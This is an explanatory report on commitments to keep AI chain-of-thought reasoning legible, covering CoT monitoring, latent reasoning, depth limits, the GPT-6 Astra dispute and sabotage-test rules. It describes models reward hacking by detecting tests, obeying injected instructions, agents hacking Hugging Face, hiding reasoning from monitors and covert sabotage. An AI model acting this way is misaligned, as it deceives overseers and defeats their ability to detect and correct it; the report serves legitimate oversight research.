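# When a commitment to legible AI reasoning should be relaxed or replaced

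## What a commitment to legible reasoning is, and what could end it

A commitment to legible reasoning is a promise by an AI developer, made alone or with others, to keep its models' written reasoning readable by people. It concerns reasoning models, the kind of large language model behind today's leading AI products. Before it answers or takes an action, such as running a command on a computer, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought (CoT), in which it breaks the problem up, tries approaches and corrects itself. Developers can read this text or have a second AI system flag anything suspicious in it, a practice known as CoT monitoring.

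The practice has caught misbehavior before. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which models exploited flaws in their training tasks, or obeyed instructions planted on a web page, and wrote in their chains of thought that they were doing so, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

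### Why models write their reasoning down

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A transformer produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, it makes a single pass from the bottom layer to the top, during which nothing travels back down. Each layer takes in numbers from the layer below, both at the current position in the text and at earlier positions, and computes new numbers for the layer above.

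A hypothetical model with 100 layers might work out an intermediate result by layer 60 and need another 80 layers of work on that result to solve the problem. Only 40 remain. Later positions in the text can look up the result, but only in layers above the 60th, so they also have at most 40 layers left. Extra positions let the model do more work in parallel, but they do not allow a longer sequence of steps. Writing the result down does, because each token the model outputs is fed back in at the first layer and all 100 layers are available again. Without writing anything down, this model can chain together at most 100 steps, a limit researchers call the opaque serial depth. If it writes 1,000 tokens, it can chain together up to 100,000 steps.

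Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. They call this the externalized reasoning property. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but the readability comes from training on human text, which leaves models with a strong tendency to use words roughly as humans do. The architecture doesn't prevent a model from giving ordinary words private meanings, or from writing harmless-looking steps while keeping the incriminating ones inside its forward passes.

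On easier tasks, the architecture doesn't force models to write out their reasoning. They often do so anyway, and in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the same work, Korbak (2025) adds that they often fail to keep information out of the text when told to. This tendency helps a monitor, but training could remove it, and a model aware of the monitor might suppress it. So the argument for relying on the text is strongest where the dangerous act needs long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst cases do, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, but they leave open how far this holds in general.

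### Legible, faithful and monitorable

People use these three words loosely, and arguments about when to give up a commitment often depend on which one is meant. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program so that it passes its tests. The agent instead writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

If the chain of thought reads "too hard to fix, I'll detect the tests and return what they want", it is legible, and a monitor can catch the cheat. If it instead describes an honest repair in plain English, it is just as legible but doesn't help the monitor. If it records the cheat in a private shorthand, it may be accurate, but nobody can read it. The agent might also write that it will detect the tests because time is short, when the actual cause was a remark in its instructions that only the test results count. That chain of thought is unfaithful because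 it misreports the cause of the behaviour, but the monitor still catches the cheat.

Legibility is whether people can read the text. Faithfulness is how accurately the text reports the causes of what the model does. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect misbehaviour from what it can see, here mainly the chain of thought. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) also separates monitorability from faithfulness, because it requires that an observer can detect the property in question but not that the written reasoning caused the decision. Davies and Bearman are stricter and make monitoring depend on five conditions: the text exists and the model needs it for complex reasoning, people can read it, it matches the computation (faithfulness), the monitor catches harm, and reading the text adds something to watching the model's actions alone. In his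 talk, Korbak takes a more relaxed view and suspects that researchers overstate unfaithfulness because they test it on tasks where the model didn't need a chain of thought.

The mixed case favours the looser definition, at least for a monitor that looks for one known kind of misbehaviour. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to know why the model cheated and whether it will do so again. Davies and Bearman's last condition also matters, because the commitment protects legibility for the sake of monitorability. A perfectly readable chain of thought is a poor reason to accept any drawbacks if it gives a monitor no information beyond what the actions already show.

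Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers and never writes as text. Every transformer does some of it in every pass, but the worry is about designs that allow far more. Some pass a string of numbers from one step to the next where a standard model would pass a word. Others use what researchers call recurrent depth, running a token through the same layers several times before producing a word. These designs are attractive because plain English is a slow way for a model to pass information to itself. Latent reasoning is informally called "neuralese", though some people also use the word for written text that has drifted until nobody can follow it. The two problems need different remedies, because a rule about architecture can prevent the extra latent reasoning but not the drift in written text.

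### What the 2025 position paper recommended

Korbak and colleagues' July 2025 paper remains the common reference point for the debate. Its 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. They recommend that developers build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents released with a model), and weigh monitorability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

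The paper gives three examples of the last recommendation. A developer considering a new architecture without a monitorable chain of thought "might consider whether to proceed", and should document the decision in the system card if it deploys the model. A developer whose model becomes less monitorable during training might prefer to return to an earlier saved version of the model (a checkpoint). If training on the reasoning itself made a model much better aligned with its developer's intentions but slightly less monitorable, the developer might decide that the tradeoff was justified.

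None of this is binding, and the authors state in a footnote that their views are their own and not their employers'. They also warn against an unconditional effort to preserve chains of thought in their present form. Process supervision, which is training that shapes the reasoning directly, might turn out to be a powerful way to make models safer, and they think such an effort could miss it. They make no recommendation on whether developers should show chains of thought to users, since publicity might push companies to train the text to look respectable.

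Events in September 2026 showed how little this advice constrains a developer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the paper's 41 authors, did not deny it. He replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4 (2023). In its system card, OpenAI acknowledged a substantial decrease in monitorability, and it released the model. This can fairly be read as close to what the paper advises, which is to weigh the loss and document it, except that OpenAI has still not categorically confirmed the design, as Davies and Bearman note. Anyone who thinks OpenAI should not have released the model needs a stronger standard than the paper's advice.

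### Four things a developer can promise

A stronger commitment has to specify what the developer gives up. The promises proposed so far are of four kinds, and a developer could combine them.

The commitment can limit a model's architecture, ruling out designs that allow much latent reasoning. This limit applies before training begins, and an outsider with access to the specifications can check it without testing the model's behaviour. One participant in the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that unbounded serial depth has a precise mathematical definition, so a rule against it is feasible to write. However, such a rule does not govern what the model writes.

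A developer can promise to limit training pressure on the chain of thought, which means not rewarding or punishing the model for what the text contains. Korbak and colleagues report that when OpenAI researchers included a chain-of-thought monitor in the training reward, the model's reasoning became harder to monitor. The danger is that the model learns to leave the bad intention out of the text and misbehaves anyway. It is hard to decide how much the promise should cover, because pressure also arrives indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answer to please people can make the reasoning more pleasing too. Even using a monitor to find and fix loopholes in training tasks may, over many training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor misses. A promise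 limited to direct pressure is easy to state but leaves these routes open, and extending it to all of them would rule out much ordinary training.

A third kind of promise requires a tested level of oversight but no particular design. The post that opened the same forum discussion proposes that companies use a model internally only if it fails, even after good elicitation, to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. Testers need it because the test is whether the model could evade the monitor, not whether it would by default. The monitor may use any interpretability technique (a method of reading a model's internal numbers) that the company uses in practice. A company with good enough tools could therefore pass even if nobody could read the model's chain of thought.

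The weakest promise is disclosure alone, which constrains only what a developer reports. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls on companies to share evidence about how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators, one for each link in their chain. When they audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company had reported all five, but each indicator had been reported by at least one of them, so reporting all five looks feasible. Disclosure gets its force from reputation and from the assurance it gives competitors, and Davies and Bearman concede that, judging by the Astra release, reputation may not be enough.

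A developer can keep one of these promises and still lose what another would have protected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without a chain of thought. A developer could therefore keep its architecture, put no pressure on the chain of thought, and still end up with a less monitorable model, and only a test or a disclosure rule would reveal this.

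### Relaxing, replacing and letting lapse

"Ending" a commitment can mean relaxing it, replacing it, or letting it lapse. Developers relax a commitment when they keep it on looser terms, such as allowing a little more hidden depth, or some training on the reasoning where the safety gain is large. They replace it when they substitute another safeguard that does the same job. They let it lapse when they drop it with nothing in its place, either because a set date has passed or because they have concluded that it no longer serves a purpose.

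All three already appear in partial form in existing documents. The position paper allows process supervision that reduces monitorability by a small amount, which is a relaxation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers text-based reasoning "until" interpretability offers similar insight, which is the outline of a replacement clause. Korbak and colleagues would have developers publish monitorability results "unless and until" the evaluations demonstrably lack safety value, at which point the duty would lapse.

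The evidence needed depends on how the commitment would change or end. Someone who wants to relax it has to show that the loss would be small. Someone who wants to replace it has to show that the new safeguard works, and showing that the old one is weak is not enough. Letting the commitment lapse as useless requires evidence that the reasoning text no longer helps. If it expires on a set date, no evidence is needed unless the drafters required some.

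### Three proposed exit conditions

An exit condition is a situation, specified in advance, in which a commitment is relaxed, replaced or ended. People have proposed three for the commitment to legible reasoning, and each can also be used to argue for keeping it more firmly.

The first is a capability gap so large that developers give up too much by keeping their models readable instead of letting them reason latently. This sacrifice is often called the monitorability tax. The case for leaving is that a careful developer which falls behind loses its influence over how the strongest models are built, while its customers move to models that nobody can read. But a large gap also means that hidden reasoning contributes heavily to what the models can do, which is when oversight of it matters most. And a commitment that developers drop once it becomes difficult only constrains them while it is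 easy to keep. Davies and Bearman see a coordination problem, in which each company hesitates to accept the monitorability tax without assurance that its competitors will too. If they are right, a growing gap may be a reason to bring more companies into the commitment before anyone leaves it.

Another proposed condition is a working substitute, most likely interpretability tools that can read latent reasoning directly. If such tools give as much insight as the text does, developers can drop the commitment and still achieve its purpose. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues judged that reliable, practical tools for overseeing AI agents would need further research breakthroughs. They also argued for several layers of monitoring that don't fail in the same cases, and on that view developers should use a working substitute alongside the text. Researchers can also compare what a monitor picks out in the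 text with what interpretability tools find inside the model, which should help them test both methods. A developer that gives up the text early loses one way to find out whether the substitute works, so a promising but unproven tool is a reason to keep the text for longer.

The remaining condition is degradation, where the chain of thought no longer shows enough to be worth protecting. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that harmless-looking text can create a false sense of safety, and a developer gains little by preserving such text. But degradation may be repairable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) gave extra training to three test models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, rewarding text that was informative about the model's own output. Monitorability improved in all three. This repair is itself a form of training pressure on the chain of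 thought, so a strict promise against such pressure would forbid it. A developer might have to relax that promise to restore the monitorability it was meant to protect.

Degradation also differs from the other two conditions because a developer can cause it largely through neglect. If poor monitorability were enough to end the commitment, a developer that wanted to leave could let the reasoning text degrade and then use that as its justification. An exit clause would therefore have to depend on what caused the decline and whether the developer had tried to reverse it. This will not always be clear, since some of the decline seems to come with more capable models whatever the developer does.

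## The case for a fixed limit on hidden reasoning

Supporters of an architecture-based commitment want developers to rule out, before training begins, designs with much latent reasoning. Several of their arguments come from the forum thread *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, where Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed relying on a test of oversight instead. The participant who answered him at greatest length ("his critic" below) thought the proposal was better than no commitment but also wanted a rule about architecture.

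### Why decide before training

By the time a company can test a new model, its staff have put a lot of work into it and the company has several reasons to release it. If the test goes badly, people can argue about, for example, how much elicitation is fair and whether the test resembles the way the company will use the model. Hubinger's critic predicts that this argument will recur with every model and that the decision will lean towards release. Hubinger replies in advance that a company can always improve its monitor, or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor. But undoing an architecture means paying for the training run again, so the critic expects companies to try something cheaper, such as a little extra training to repair monitorability, and then to argue about whether it worked.

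Tests also cover only misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of, whereas a chain of thought can reveal things a developer wasn't looking for. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a good score on a sabotage test would not have helped investigators work out what had happened. Peter Wildeford, policy director of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed out to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the attack.

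The critic's remaining argument is that a new design might leave a model's no-CoT capability (what it can do without writing a chain of thought) unchanged at first but make it grow faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that current models can do four-minute tasks without a chain of thought, and that this figure doubles every year. A company adopts a design under which it doubles every six months. The first model with the new design also manages four minutes, so testing reveals no problem. Six months later, models with the old and new designs would manage roughly six and eight minutes, a difference that could easily be noise. After two years they would manage 16 and 64 minutes, but by then the company will have put two years of engineering into the new design.

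Another participant in the thread disagreed, because clear evidence that a design harms monitorability should make it easier to get the design removed from the next training run than suspicion alone would. That is surely right when the evidence exists in time. The timing argument applies when it doesn't, but it is unproven. The critic's illustration was a "cartoonish" plot, and nobody in the thread named a design known to behave this way. Such a limit might rule out something harmless, and developers might never find out. Still, this is the hardest of the three arguments to answer, because it holds even if everyone runs the tests honestly.

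A rule also needs some way to bind competitors, because of the coordination problem between companies. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes three, focusing on designs that eliminate the chain of thought. If keeping reasoning readable is only a small disadvantage, companies could agree among themselves to do it. If the disadvantage is larger, a government might have to require readable reasoning of all sufficiently advanced models, or refuse to buy models without it. If that would only move the work abroad, governments would need an international agreement.

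Which of these is necessary depends on the size of the monitorability tax, and nobody knows how large it will be. When Delaney and colleagues informally asked technical safety researchers, the median guess was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches human-level generality, but the researchers disagreed enormously. In all three kinds of agreement, an architectural rule lets the parties compare specifications without first agreeing on how to test a model. But they would have to show those specifications to somebody, and companies currently guard them closely.

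### Turning hidden depth into a number

"Not much latent reasoning" has to become a number before anyone can enforce it. Counting layers is the obvious approach, but it is unclear what should count as one. A layer may contain several operations in sequence, and a new design may not have layers in the usual sense. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, borrow a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. It works as follows:

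1. Write the model's computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each perform one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.
2. Count the gates on the longest path from input to output. This is the circuit's depth. Gates that work side by side add nothing to it, so it measures how many steps have to follow one another.
3. Many different circuits can compute the same function, so take the depth of the shallowest. Leave out absurdly large circuits, because a giant table listing the answer to every possible input could make a very deep model look shallow.
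4. Mark the points at which a person can read what is passing through, such as the prompt and each written token. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between such points.

In symbols, it is the maximum of Depth(*f*ᵤ) over all readable points *u*, where *f*ᵤ is the function that computes *u* from the readable points before it. Depth(*f*) is the length of the longest path in the shallowest permitted circuit for *f*.

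Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, which takes two steps. The second layer takes four steps. Each of its neurons multiplies its four inputs by weights in parallel (one step), adds the results in pairs and then adds the two sums (two steps), and applies its function (one step). The output multiplies and adds but applies no function, which takes three steps and brings the total to nine.

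Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is usually intractable, but any circuit that performs the model's computation gives an upper bound on the depth required. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the smallest model examined, with one billion parameters (learned weights), to 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. According to the formula used to calculate these bounds, doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps for the largest model.

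A model's design strongly affects its depth, meaning how many computational steps it can do in sequence without producing readable text. In a standard transformer, depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Some latent-reasoning designs feed the final hidden state back into the first layer without producing a readable token, so a thousand hidden steps give roughly a thousand times the depth. If a model can also store, read and rewrite hidden states in a memory that lasts between conversations, neither the number of layers nor the length of the text limits the depth.

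Brown-Cohen and colleagues have also released a program that estimates depth in seconds. Its estimates for the Gemma models are about 28 percent higher than the hand calculations. The program needs only the architecture, so a developer could check a proposed design against a limit before training the model.

Redwood Research has built a more specific version, called NLS depth, which differs mainly in what counts as a readable point. Before any later training, the model must have learned to produce ordinary text (or code, images and the like) at that point. It may not add new symbols without human meanings, and its developers may not repurpose the tokens to carry some other kind of data. Training also may not send corrections backwards through the token as if it were a set of internal numbers. These conditions restrict how developers build and train the model but don't require the resulting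 text to be readable, so a chain of thought that drifts into gibberish during ordinary training still counts.

Redwood's rough formula for the depth of a standard transformer is the number of layers × (4 log₂ *width* + log₂ *text length* + 17). Width is how many numbers the model holds for each token, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Redwood says that no open chain-of-thought model exceeds 17,000.

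These figures depend on how they are calculated. Redwood's gates can do more in a single step than those Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, and its bound for the smallest Gemma model is 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that they calculated by hand. A numerical limit therefore has to specify the method. Redwood suggests that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both the same way.

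The measure can also count trivial work as reasoning. About 12,200 steps in the longest path through DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, come from repeatedly rescaling small tables of 16 numbers. No dangerous thinking could happen in those steps, and Redwood regards the result as a flaw in its definition. Redwood would treat such cases as exceptions, which is sensible, but somebody would have to judge them.

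### How looped transformers work

Looped transformers, the usual form of recurrent depth, are the hardest designs to place under such a limit. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains them through Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 with 22 layers. A token's internal numbers go through all 22 layers in order, then through all 22 again, before the model produces the next token. The design is attractive because the computation is 44 layers deep but the model stores weights for only 22. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192.

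A looped model can still write a chain of thought. Kahn describes the final answer as the model's only natural-language output, which confuses looping with designs that replace written reasoning altogether. Looping adds computation before each written token, but it does not carry a growing hidden state from one token to the next beyond what any transformer already passes along. A 32-layer model run twice has the same depth as an ordinary 64-layer model and is not obviously harder to monitor.

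An ordinary model has the depth its designers gave it, but whoever runs Huginn, an experimental 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025, can choose its depth. Huginn has two blocks at the start, four in the middle that it can repeat, and two at the end. Its developers made the depth adjustable by varying the number of passes through the middle blocks during training. With one pass it is eight blocks deep, and with 64 it is 260 blocks deep, using the same weights. Raschka notes that scores on a test of everyday common sense stopped improving after about eight passes, while maths and coding benefited from more.

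Large loop counts may be impractical. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a 2026 forum post, reports that larger looped models have tended to use fewer loops than Huginn, though its author took most of this from an AI-written literature summary. None of these systems is close to the size of a frontier model.

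### How low a limit has to be

Several people have suggested where to draw the line between ordinary transformers and worrying latent reasoning. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, counts a model as relying mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing through words or parts of words that make sense to some human readers. He puts a single pass through GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, at about 400 such operations. A looped version of GPT-3 could therefore make about 250 passes before writing a token and stay within his limit.

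*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an earlier post by the Astra post's author, sets a stricter limit of 10,000 operations, on the grounds that current models perform at most about 500 per pass. These are large operations, such as multiplying whole matrices, and each may take a dozen or more steps in a circuit. Gemma's 11,662 counts circuit steps, so it does not put Gemma over the limit.

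Pachocki's factor of two for Astra is relative to GPT-4, whose depth OpenAI has not published. If that depth is close to GPT-3's, the proposed limits compare like this:

| Limit | Passes allowed per written token | Would Astra comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Roger's 100,000 operations | 250 | Yes, easily |
| 10,000 operations, from *13 Arguments* | 25 | Yes, easily |
| Twice the depth of GPT-4 | 2 | Yes, on Pachocki's figure |
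| No looping at all | 1 | No, if it is a looped model |

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks generous limits are close to worthless. He asked experts in circuit complexity about this kind of argument, and so far they agree that a bound on a circuit's depth reveals little unless it is very low. He calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". The Astra post takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already exceed a hundred operations.

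The evidence in the same post supports him. In experiments on open models that its author helped run, models with 1.3 times as many layers could complete tasks twice as long without a chain of thought. If that result is taken at face value, doubling the number of layers would increase task length about sixfold. The author warns that the experiments had several confounders and that looping the same weights probably helps less than adding new layers. The post also cites a much less alarming rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage.

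After the Hugging Face attack, the author came to think that subverting oversight takes less hidden reasoning than they had assumed. In the post, they judge that twice GPT-4's depth is probably too little for a model to work out a robust way to mislead its overseers about its actions, but that ten or twenty times might be enough. At 400 operations per pass, twenty times GPT-4's depth is 8,000 operations, which is under the author's earlier limit of 10,000 and a small fraction of Roger's.

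So a limit at either of those lines would come too late to prevent what its supporters fear. Irving's objection also makes it hard to defend any limit as a guarantee, because existing models may already be too deep for anyone to prove that they cannot reason dangerously in a single pass. A limit set at a low multiple of current depth can still serve the more modest purpose of preventing a sudden change to designs with hundreds or thousands of times as much hidden depth, when people already have some experience of how models at the permitted depth behave.

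### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

No binding limit of this kind existed in September 2026, when the question first arose over a frontier model. Days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that the model used recurrent depth and that OpenAI was restricting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

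Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a nonprofit on AI safety standards, wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Tech Brew reported that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research warned the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI's Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, did not know whether Astra's chain of thought would be much harder to monitor, but said that OpenAI could massively increase the recurrence if it pushed the technique further.

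Pachocki answered within hours, after Adler's post. He gave the factor-of-two figure and said he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. He also conceded that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Other OpenAI researchers made similar statements about the depth.

Greenblatt welcomed the figure but pointed out that it could reflect a low setting that OpenAI was able to raise. He asked whether OpenAI could readily run Astra at a much greater depth and get better performance, perhaps after a tiny amount of extra training. He also asked whether Astra's ability to reason without writing, or to evade a monitor, had jumped above the existing trend, and whether the design would make it natural to increase depth massively in a later training run. Readers can't answer these questions from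 a single figure for the deployed model. The last question also matters for competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

Adler's charge is hard to support if it means that OpenAI broke a written rule. The position paper by Korbak and colleagues left the choice of architecture to developers. The Frontier Model Forum used similarly soft language about another threat to the chain of thought in its January 2026 brief, asking developers to "prefer not to" train it to look nice, "all else equal". If the report is right, OpenAI did break a shared expectation that the leading companies would avoid recurrence. People had treated that expectation as a red line without agreeing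 on where the line was.

Kahn reports that Pachocki promised to share more about Astra's architecture. The outside estimates are inferences. The Astra post guesses three or four loops, assuming that a single pass is somewhat shallower than GPT-4's. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary blocks. He doubts that looping contributes much to the shorter, less informative reasoning that OpenAI's system card describes, since more capable models often need fewer written steps anyway. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

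Redwood also points out that comparing Astra with GPT-4 could understate the increase in depth. OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and still satisfy Pachocki's statement that it is within a factor of two of GPT-4. Redwood estimates that ordinary scaling would take three to four years to double a model's depth.

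To settle the dispute, a limit would have needed a named public model as its baseline and an agreed way of calculating depth. It would also have needed to cover the deepest setting at which the model works well, since a limit on the deployed setting alone would not restrict the deeper settings on Greenblatt's dial. Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose architecture specifications, among other things, and cite opaque serial depth as a relevant measure. Without that disclosure, an outsider can't tell whether a company has kept even a well-written promise.

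### How a company could leave

The fixed limit would permit more designs if people learned to read hidden reasoning. Under the definition used by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, somebody has to declare which points in the computation are readable, and that declaration can change. If a tool could reliably turn a model's hidden states into text that people understand, those states would become readable points. The measured depth would fall, and a design that used to break the limit would comply without a change to the rule.

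*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) gives a similar condition for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A developer needs either a model with a transparent written chain of thought or, for a model without one, a separate system that extracts reasoning that can be monitored but may not be faithful.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning using only what they see at that point, including questions that other testers chose to make them fail. The other is to look at what training rewarded. If training mostly taught the model to imitate human text at that point, its words there probably mean what they appear to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that neither approach gives a clean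 definition and that people will have to make significant judgment calls.

Redwood's version is much stricter. A company could insert a translator that turns hidden states into English and back, then claim that the model reasons in text. But if training rewards the translator for preserving everything in the hidden states, it may use English words as an arbitrary code, so Redwood doesn't count such text as readable. Redwood also thinks tools for reading a model's internals are unlikely to fully replace the chain of thought, and expects them to work less well as models grow. A commitment that uses NLS depth would need a separate exit clause, because better tools would not reduce that depth.

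I expect the looser definition to bring back some of the problems that a fixed limit should avoid. A company that wants to leave the commitment would argue that its tool makes the hidden states readable, and it may already have a finished model whose release depends on the answer. One remedy is to require the company to demonstrate this on smaller models of the same design before the main training run. But if Redwood is right about scale, success on a small model is weak evidence about a large one.

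On this view, a capability gap is not grounds for ending the commitment, because the limit exists for the case in which hidden reasoning has become valuable. In practice, a gap might still end it. One author of the policy options paper guesses that latent reasoning will probably win out if readable reasoning costs more than about three times as much. The same author worries that if companies held back together and then all gave up at once, they would put their accumulated computing power into newly permitted designs, and capabilities could jump suddenly. That risk is a reason to raise a limit in small steps, with time to study the models at each one, though a schedule would not stop companies that had already decided to abandon it.

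### Ordinary scaling

The main weakness of a fixed limit is that models can do more unwritten reasoning without any design change that the limit forbids. One participant in the neuralese thread observed that larger models do more computation for every token they write, and that companies also try to make them use fewer tokens. Both should improve unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. A company could stay within any limit on depth and still move towards larger models with shorter reasoning.

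NLS depth was not meant to measure all of a model's unwritten reasoning. Redwood Research notes that training a model to do several written steps in a single pass leaves its depth unchanged. Depth also grows more slowly than model size. Among open models, it has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, which are those the model uses for each token. Redwood combines this with a standard rule for scaling models and concludes that depth grows with about the eighth root of the computing power used in training. At that rate, training could use 256 times as much computing power before a model's depth doubled. A limit of twice the present depth would allow all of that growth, however much the model's unwritten reasoning improved.

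Supporters can fairly reply that the slow growth makes the limit practical. Ordinary progress would rarely reach it, while a latent-reasoning design with a thousand hidden steps would exceed it immediately. In his 2025 talk, Korbak called a move to such designs probably the most worrying threat to monitorability, and the limit is best suited to that threat. But a limit on depth would not address the decline that Pachocki attributes to other causes.

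## The case for a commitment that depends on test results

Supporters of an outcome-based commitment want developers to promise a level of oversight, measured by tests, but remain free to choose the model's design. A test can detect a decline in monitorability whatever the cause, including causes that a limit on depth misses. Evan Hubinger gave the clearest version of this proposal in the forum thread on neuralese.

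### What Hubinger proposes

Hubinger starts from the risk reports in which AI companies argue that their models are safe enough to use. He thinks the reports' most important argument is that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without an audit or a monitor catching them. That argument relies heavily on the chain of thought. Such sabotage is hard enough that current models need to write out the details, and they are still not very good at controlling what they write.

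Hubinger therefore thinks that almost all of the harm from latent reasoning, and from training against the chain of thought, comes from making sabotage easier to hide. People who defend these techniques mostly claim that oversight would still work, either because training on the reasoning would lead models to write out more of it or because interpretability tools would make up for the missing text. Hubinger answers that if they are right, they should be able to show it in tests. Both sides could then accept the same rule without first agreeing on who is right.

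Under his rule, a company may use a model internally only if the model fails such a test. Each run gives the model a main task, such as an ordinary engineering job, and a difficult sabotage task to carry out in secret. A monitor of about the same capability watches, using any interpretability technique that the company uses in practice. Hubinger suggests existing evaluations of this type, such as SHADE-Arena. (To avoid confusion, "passing" below means that the company passes, because its model did not get away with sabotage.)

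The rule applies to internal use, so it takes effect before any customer sees the model. This matters because models work on the company's own code and research, where sabotage could do lasting damage. Hubinger would start with a joint statement from the companies, a call for legislation, or a related transparency measure, and does not expect a full ban at first.

### The exit inside the rule

Suppose a company trains a looped model and the monitor misses some of its sabotage because part of the planning no longer appears in the text. The company can improve the monitor, perhaps with a tool that reads the model's internal numbers, until it catches the sabotage again, or it can undo the change that hid the planning. If the company does neither, it can't use the model.

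If the commitment depends on test results, nobody has to announce that readable reasoning is no longer necessary. A company whose interpretability tools are good enough to pass the tests without readable reasoning may stop protecting it. If those tools stop working on a larger model, the company would need readable reasoning again. A company whose models have become unreadable, and which has no such tools, must develop them or go back to readable models. Hubinger's critic liked that the requirement changes as monitoring improves, because it had seemed impossible for companies to agree on a fixed cap on capabilities.

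Under this rule, a developer that lets its models' reasoning degrade through neglect also can't use the result as an excuse to leave the commitment, because poor monitorability makes the developer fail the test.

Returning to readable text may be harder than the rule implies, though. Companies would test each model separately, but they may keep an architecture for several generations. If a company gives up readable text because its tools work on this year's model, and the tools then fail on next year's, it may have to rebuild much of its training process. This is a realistic worry because Redwood Research expects such tools to work less well as models grow. It would be prudent to ask a company for evidence from several model sizes before it gives up readable text.

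### What a pass proves

Suppose testers run the sabotage test 100 times and the model never succeeds undetected. Let *p* be the chance that it succeeds undetected in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no such success in 100 runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

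The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. A model with a 3% success rate would more likely than not succeed undetected at least once in 23 attempts. For other numbers of runs, 3 divided by the number of runs is a good approximation of the upper limit.

| Runs without an undetected success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% gets this result |
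|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
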